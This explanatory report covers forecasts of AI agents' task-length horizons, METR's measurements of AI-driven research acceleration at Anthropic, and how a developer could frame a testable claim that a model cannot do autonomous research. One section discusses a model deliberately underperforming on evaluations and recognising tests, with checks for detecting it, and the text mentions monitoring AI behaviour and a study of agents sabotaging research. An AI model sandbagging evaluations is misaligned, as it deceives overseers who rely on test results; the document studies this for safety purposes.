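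In both cases each doubling would take less time than the one before. The next table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before it. The 10% is only an illustration.

| Projection to 167 hours | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 hours | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
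| From 3 hours | 16 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| From 16 minutes | 22 months | 33 months | 51 months |

A bend of this size in the growth trend barely changes the projected date for month-long tasks if the projection starts from a task length of 40 hours, because a month of work is only two doublings away. If the projection starts from 16 minutes, the bend makes the difference between a date in 2028 and one in 2031.

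If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, because an unlimited number of doublings would fit into that time. This is called hyperbolic growth. METR compared hyperbolic, linear and exponential fits for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But those data end before the acceleration at Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about whether growth has since become faster than exponential.

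### What could slow them down

The fast growth since 2024 coincided with a large expansion of reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons* argues that this can't continue for long, because developers could expand reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small part of the training budget. A tenfold increase raises the total budget by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a 7-month doubling time in 2027.

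Ord's explanation of the recent growth also implies a slowdown. According to the post, he thinks the main driver has been inference scaling, or letting a model use more computing power while it works on a task. Each such gain makes every task more expensive to run, so budgets will eventually limit this growth. The post notes that Greenblatt has disputed this view. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no slowdown so far, though one would be hard to detect within a few months.

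Money is a longer-term limit on this growth. The same post cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that training compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. Sustaining that growth in compute after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. This could matter a great deal for AI in general, but most of the projections here reach a working month before 2030, and only the slow projections for company work depend on what happens after that.

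If the doubling time returned fully to 7 months in September 2026, the time horizon on METR's tasks would reach a working month in November 2027, 7 months later than without the slowdown. Such a slowdown therefore wouldn't add much time, unless the horizon for research is much shorter than 40 hours.

The length of the tasks could itself become an obstacle, because models learn from scores and a month-long practice task takes a long time to produce one. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, requires agents to rebuild complete programs without seeing the original source code, and every output must match the original program's. In one run, an agent worked for 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. A thousand such practice runs on a single task would cost $2.6 million. A developer pays less than the list price for its own model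 and can do the runs in parallel, but it would still wait almost three weeks for each round of scores.

Long tasks with automatic scores are also hard to find. MirrorCode is a benchmark of such tasks. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, but no model solved any of the largest programs. The models may have seen some of the original code in training.

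Agents already complete multi-week tasks of this kind, so no projection is needed for them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a more general pattern: agents finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but they do much worse on challenges that require strategic judgement. Research involves both, so the most likely slowdown may be uneven, with horizons continuing to double on work that a program can score while research as a whole falls behind. METR's main chart could fail to show this at all if most of its tasks are scored automatically.

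### Published forecasts

METR made the best-known forecast of month-long work in March 2025, when it introduced the time horizon. It wrote that if the trend of the previous six years continued, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own by the end of the decade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour, 7.4 doublings short of a working month. At 7 months per doubling, reaching a month would take 52 months, until mid-2029. The forecast was explicitly conditional on the earlier trend, and growth has since been about twice as fast. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same calculation gives May 2027.

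*METR time horizons* projected that if the faster pace held through 2027, horizons would reach about six months by early 2028. Starting from the newer figure of 40 hours in September 2026, the same pace gives a similar result of about 870 hours in January 2028, or a little over five working months. The author thought horizons of that length would probably double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's investigation suggests that Anthropic reached that doubling in October 2026, when the longest horizon reported for a public model was about a week. Anthropic's internal models were stronger, but their horizons were probably not 20 times longer. So research seems to have sped up at much shorter horizons than the author expected.

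Anthropic's forecast is close to the 3.6-month trend. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company wrote that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, is only one doubling from 40 hours.

In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028. A two-month project is 3.1 doublings from 40 hours. Task length would reach two months in August 2027 at the fast pace, or in June 2028 at 7 months per doubling. The paper's mid-2028 date is therefore late enough to allow for either a slowdown or a lag between METR's tasks and research.

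The AI Futures Project's original scenario, AI 2027, was too optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Naam writes that it had models completing tasks several months long by now and more than a year long by the end of 2027. The reported task length for Astra is about a week. According to Naam, the project's revised forecasts still predict a singularity, or runaway AI progress, fairly soon.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits predictions for 2026 that its author, who works at METR, made on January 14 of that year. About a month later, the author already considered the software engineering predictions much too conservative. A specialist's forecast for a year can look outdated within a month, so developers should be wary of relying on any single date from these projections.

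The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates, but for a different event. In its June 2026 report, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could do month-long machine-learning projects decades before it met that standard, so these dates don't support an argument that AI is unable to do research.

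### Simulated work with 200-hour agents

To explore what research would be like once horizons pass a month, Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour exercise at METR. One manager and two researchers played themselves, with their real priorities, but pretended to have agents with a 50% horizon of 200 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 hours. In the scenario, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026, when the longest horizons were about 12 hours. METR expected at the time to have 200-hour agents between February and August 2027. That expectation looks about right so far, since a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 200 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

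Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes. The players filled in a spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each hour, and Kwa, as game master, decided whether the agents succeeded. The group completed two simulated days. Most players estimated they had done one to two weeks of work in that time, a speed-up of three to five times over working with the agents of February 2026.

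Kwa used the lower estimate to relate speed to horizon. A horizon 17 times as long made research 3 times as fast, so speed would grow as the horizon to the power of 0.39:

speed-up = (new horizon / old horizon)^0.39

By this rule, each doubling of the horizon speeds research up by about 31%, and doubling the speed takes a horizon nearly six times as long. Lengthening the horizon from 40 hours to 167 would make research about 1.7 times as fast. If the upper estimate of five times is right, the exponent is 0.57 and the same increase would make research 2.3 times as fast.

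These are guesses by people imagining tools they had never used, and Kwa warns against putting much weight on the number. The players may have been too optimistic about how much they would finish. For work that is hard to verify, the result also depended on the game master's opinion of how well an agent would do. In practice, a researcher might lose much of the time saved by having to track down a poor decision that an agent made deep inside an experiment. Anthropic's staff gave even higher estimates in informal polls, and some said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

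The exercise is more useful for showing what held the players back. Agents carried out ideas as soon as someone had them, so the players spent their time understanding results, or checking the work if a task was near the limit of what the agents could do. Overnight, agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on suitable tasks such as improving a well-defined score, so the players had to arrange their projects to have such a task ready each evening. Choosing priorities and staying organised also became harder, because agents could try three ideas at once and there was little reason to try only the best one.

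Kwa then sketched a future METR project, a paper on whether groups of agents could sabotage research. It would take about 42 days, but the agents' own work, apart from running the tests, would take only about 8 hours. The rest would consist of running and fixing the tests, fine-tuning models, human work and waiting. The waits would include 10 days for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for its developer to review the findings. Some of these steps overlap, but even if the agents did their 8 hours of work instantly, the project would be less than 1% shorter.

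Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought agents could ease some of these limits by predicting what people would say. Each draft might come with the agent's prediction of a manager's comments or a survey's results, so that the researcher could revise it before asking the manager or running the survey. He compared his role to that of a principal investigator, who sets goals for a laboratory and reviews what others produce. He also expected junior staff with little experience in the field to struggle to contribute.

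In this picture, agents do much of a junior researcher's work while people still choose the goals and judge the results. This division of work came partly from the rules, because Kwa gave the agents longer time horizons but the same relative strengths and weaknesses as agents in early 2026. If agents' judgement improves along with task length, people will have less left to do than the players did.

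An AI company would also face different delays. It has to wait for large training runs, but not for another developer to grant access or review a paper. Kwa expects some organisations to face enormous competitive pressure to shorten their reviews and run experiments faster. He suggests repeating the exercise for AI research and development, where the answer would directly inform estimates of how quickly one generation of models could help produce the next.

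## Writing an inability claim that rests on task length

If agents may be able, within a year or two, to finish month-long research projects, a claim that a model can't finish them needs an end date as well as evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and co-authors, sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. An argument of the first kind has to show inability in any realistic setting. That includes a company that runs thousands of copies of a model and keeps improving its tools, so one agent's failures in one test setup are only part of the evidence needed.

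### A claim that evidence can defeat

Imagine a Model M with a 50% horizon of 10 hours on METR's kind of task. On December 1, 2026, its developer wants to argue that M can't do autonomous junior-researcher work. "M can't yet run long research projects" is too vague, because the developer could dismiss any success as too short or too lucky. This draft is better:

> Until January 31, 2027, Model M will complete fewer than one in five machine-learning research projects that would take a recent hire 120 hours or more. "Complete" means that a senior researcher would act on the result without redoing the work. M runs in our best research scaffolding, with web access, eight GPUs and $3,000 of model use per attempt, and gets half an hour of a senior colleague's time each week. We tested M on 14 projects and it completed none. We will withdraw the claim if M completes one such project, or if new prompts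 or scaffolding let it do tasks more than 50% longer than it can now.

The number of projects depends on the success rate the developer wants to rule out. If M could complete one project in five, it would fail 14 in a row only 4% of the time. If M completed one of the 14, the developer would need 22 projects in total to rule out the same rate, so it could reinstate the claim only if M failed eight more. Fixing this rule in advance stops the developer from dismissing the success as a fluke.

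The horizon helps set the expiry date. On the logistic curve with the slope from the earlier worked example, M's success rate falls to 20% at about 51 hours. If better scaffolding increased that by half, to 77 hours, reaching 120 hours would take another 0.64 doublings, or 2.3 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The January 31 expiry date is slightly earlier than that. It is probably cautious for one fixed model, since most of the growth in horizons comes from new models, and a successor to M would need its own claim.

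The margin of one half leaves less room for error than it appears to, because scaffolding built for research may help more than METR's switch between two general-purpose scaffolds did.

The time horizon can't support the claim without the 14 projects. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate. If M's true horizon were 23 hours instead of 10, its success rate would still be 20% at 118 hours, which leaves no margin for gains from better scaffolding. The projects therefore have to resemble the developer's own research. A random sample of its finished but unpublished projects would work well if they weren't in M's training data.

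### Rare successes and cheap attempts

The draft treats a model that completes one project in ten as unable to do the work. A company that can repeat the attempt may disagree. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed | Cost at $3,000 each |
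|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | $42,000 |
| 11% | 26 | $78,000 |
| 5% | 59 | $177,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $897,000 |

The 11% is what the logistic curve predicts for M on a 120-hour project. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human labour, a person would do the project for $18,000. Making 59 attempts would cost $177,000 at $3,000 each, but about $16,600, slightly less than the person, at the $282 per run that Claude Opus 5.5 cost on Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks. A company could also stop at the first success, which takes 20 attempts on average at a 5% success rate.

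The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose M succeeds 10% of the time on half of the projects and never on the other half, for an average of 5%. Fifty-nine attempts at a randomly chosen project would then have only about a 50% chance of producing a success. If M always succeeds on 5% of projects and never on the rest, the chance stays at 5% however often it tries. Copies of one model share the same training and often the same weaknesses. In METR's repeated runs on shorter tasks, models succeeded every time or failed every time on a task more often than they would have if the runs were independent. The developer can estimate how correlated M's attempts are by running it several times on each project with varied prompts and starting ideas, as a company that wanted the result would.

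Someone also has to recognise the good result. At a 5% success rate, 59 attempts produce about three good results and 56 bad ones. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones would accept about eight results, fewer than three of them good. If the reviewer accepts only 1% of the bad ones, about five in six accepted results are good. This accuracy is easy to reach when a program can measure the result, as in a contest to train a model faster. But carefully reviewing a claim about why a training method works might take two hours, so 59 reviews would take 118 hours, almost as long as the project itself.

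No single success rate separates ability from inability, because 1% may be enough for work that a program can score, while 10% may be useless for work that only an expert can judge. The developer would do better to state the total it could spend on a project and test whether M can produce a usable result with as many attempts and automated reviews as that money buys.

### Splitting the project

A 120-hour project might also be split into thirty four-hour tasks, each given to a different agent. On the curve, M succeeds at 68% of four-hour tasks. Without any checking, all thirty tasks would succeed in only about one project in 85,000. But if a reliable check catches each failure and M can try each task up to five times, the whole project succeeds 91% of the time, so a model with a 10-hour horizon would routinely complete three-week projects.

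The result depends heavily on how often the check passes bad parts. If it passes one in twenty, only about half of the finished projects have no faulty parts. The calculation also assumes that a correct division into parts exists from the start, that the parts fit together, and that retries are independent. In research, the second week's tasks usually depend on what the first week revealed. A search over training settings divides well, but an investigation into why a comparison looks suspiciously good doesn't, because each clue changes what to look at next.

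If a person writes the thirty briefs and joins the results, M is providing research assistance, but if a coordinating agent does this, the group of agents is working autonomously, even though no single agent had a task longer than four hours. The tests behind the claim should therefore include teams of agents that share files, such as the AiScientist system, which raised scores on machine-learning competitions, and should count the team's result as M's.

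Passing a test on whole projects still wouldn't rule out harm from a series of small improvements. The developer could test for that separately by letting M attempt such a series.

### Underperforming on purpose

All of these tests assume that M tries to succeed. If M held back on purpose, more test projects wouldn't reveal this, and the argument would depend on M's intentions after all.

Developers already treat this as a premise that needs evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case about misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that Anthropic might be underestimating both these capabilities and how often models recognise evaluations. A developer can compare a model's test results with its ordinary work, or train it on similar tasks and see whether its scores rise more than the training explains. Neither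 check is conclusive, so the developer should withdraw its claim if either one reveals an unexplained gap.

The table shows how the draft could change in response to these objections.

| Part of the claim | First draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Model | M | M and all versions fine-tuned from it, alone or in teams |
| Budget | $3,000 per attempt | $177,000 per project, for any number of attempts and reviews |
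| Excluded work | Projects of 120 hours or more | The same, with results reported separately for work that a program can score |
| Success rate | Below 20% per attempt | Below 20% of projects completed within the whole budget |
| Margin | Tasks half as long again | The same, built in by testing on 80-hour projects |
| Expiry | January 31, 2027 | The same date, or the next major scaffolding release if earlier |
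| Withdrawal | One completed project, or scaffolding gains beyond the margin | Also a verified success outside the test, or signs that M held back |

Testing M on 14 projects at the full budget would cost up to $2.5 million for the agents alone. The developer could save most of that by starting with a few attempts per project, since one success would disprove the claim. M might well fail to meet the revised standard. If its success rate were 11% on every project and the reviews were reliable, M would complete nearly all 14 projects within the budget, and the developer would learn that it needs a different safety argument.

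### When assistance alone speeds up development

Even a well-tested inability claim based on task length could fail to cover the larger danger. A model that never finishes a project alone may still help people finish theirs much faster, which would bring the next model sooner and leave less time to check it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, measures this effect from inside a developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

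METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the three unreleased models' code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and reports that their training runs finished between July and October.

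Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year, it would now be rising by about 28. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how much the estimate changes under other choices, and Infobae gives an earlier figure from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
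|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| The same, across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 still unsurprising |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a scale based on everyone's models misses some of Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would weaken the finding much more than the second.

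METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. A task-length claim about M would be irrelevant to a speed-up that comes mostly from assistance.

The evidence from Anthropic's staff is harder to use. Staff reported a 12-fold gain with the latest internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In a May report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) warned that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions of this kind accurately. Counting output also has problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but says this almost certainly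 overstates the real gain.

Self-reports and the measured pace can differ so much partly because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power a company uses to test ideas. If it stays fixed, making labour 12 times as effective speeds up progress by a factor of 12^0.55, or 3.9. Making labour four times as effective speeds up progress by a factor of 2.1, which is close to METR's estimate. But an earlier fourfold claim was also doubted. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast.

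### Disputes over the cause

The economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to other inputs. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection more specific in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, using Greenblatt's formula. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

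METR's finding that training compute didn't start growing faster doesn't settle this, because compute for experiments is a separate input. But if the company bought that compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the purchase. Tadepalli's argument is therefore most useful for policy, since it suggests that limits on R&D compute would slow the process, and less useful for showing that AI's role was small.

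Other explanations don't fit the timing well. Rodriguez notes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research gets harder as easy ideas run out, so speeding it up takes a remarkable increase in some input.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long, according to Zvi. METR could disclose which findings depended on redacted material. It also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

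Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. His statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

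That concern is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for a number with large consequences. A separate arrangement announced in October may help with future reviews. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees can publish assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, though Anthropic may still redact information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

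### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors asked whether the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research can keep itself going. That depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is. If research becomes m times as fast after one doubling of ability, and the next doubling needs d times as much research, the next doubling takes d/m times as long, so the loop accelerates if m is larger than d. A doubling of research speed is therefore not enough by itself to show a runaway process.

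Kwa's exercise with simulated agents suggested that each doubling of the time horizon makes research about 31% faster, so m would be 1.31. If the next doubling needs 20% more research than the last, it takes 8% less time. If it needs 50% more, it takes 15% longer, and the loop slows unless the company adds people or compute. The 31% is only a guess, and nobody has a good public estimate of d, which measures how much more research each doubling needs. Naam thinks the loop is still 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, while METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year.

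None of these quantities is a task length, so a developer worried about the loop needs a second claim, with its own evidence and limits. The developer might claim that research is moving less than 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and commit to withdrawing the claim if two successive models arrive ahead of a published trend.

### How Anthropic has argued the point

In 2026, Anthropic's published arguments shifted from whether its models could do the work to how fast the work was going. Its February risk report relied on internal AI research evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public, although Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it.

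In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the survey was small and coarse and its framing made the answers hard to trust. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it. Missing this possibility is also the main weakness of a task-length argument, and better tests of what a model can do alone wouldn't have fixed it.

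In its August report, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this estimate than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such scores can support an inability claim only if the developer says beforehand what score would count as being able to substitute.

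METR examined the August argument with access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15, the report's cut-off date, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

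They could disagree over such a small difference because the threshold depends on the comparison. Anthropic's policy is to compare its pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without them. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's October figures, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so its actual pace was only 1.6 times the pace without AI. If the true acceleration were 3, the same calculation would give 2.1, so METR's range allows for either answer.

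Ajeya Cotra of METR read the October findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

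The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows the company to act on expected as well as observed acceleration. This is sensible when benchmark scores record research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it expects to cause the acceleration, or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's report. Readers therefore can't tell what result would have led to the opposite decision.

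Anthropic has met the threshold, so it can no longer base its case on being below it. Its policy calls for what it describes as "eyes on everything", which means recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans systematic alignment assessments, including adversarial tests and studies of the models' internal workings.
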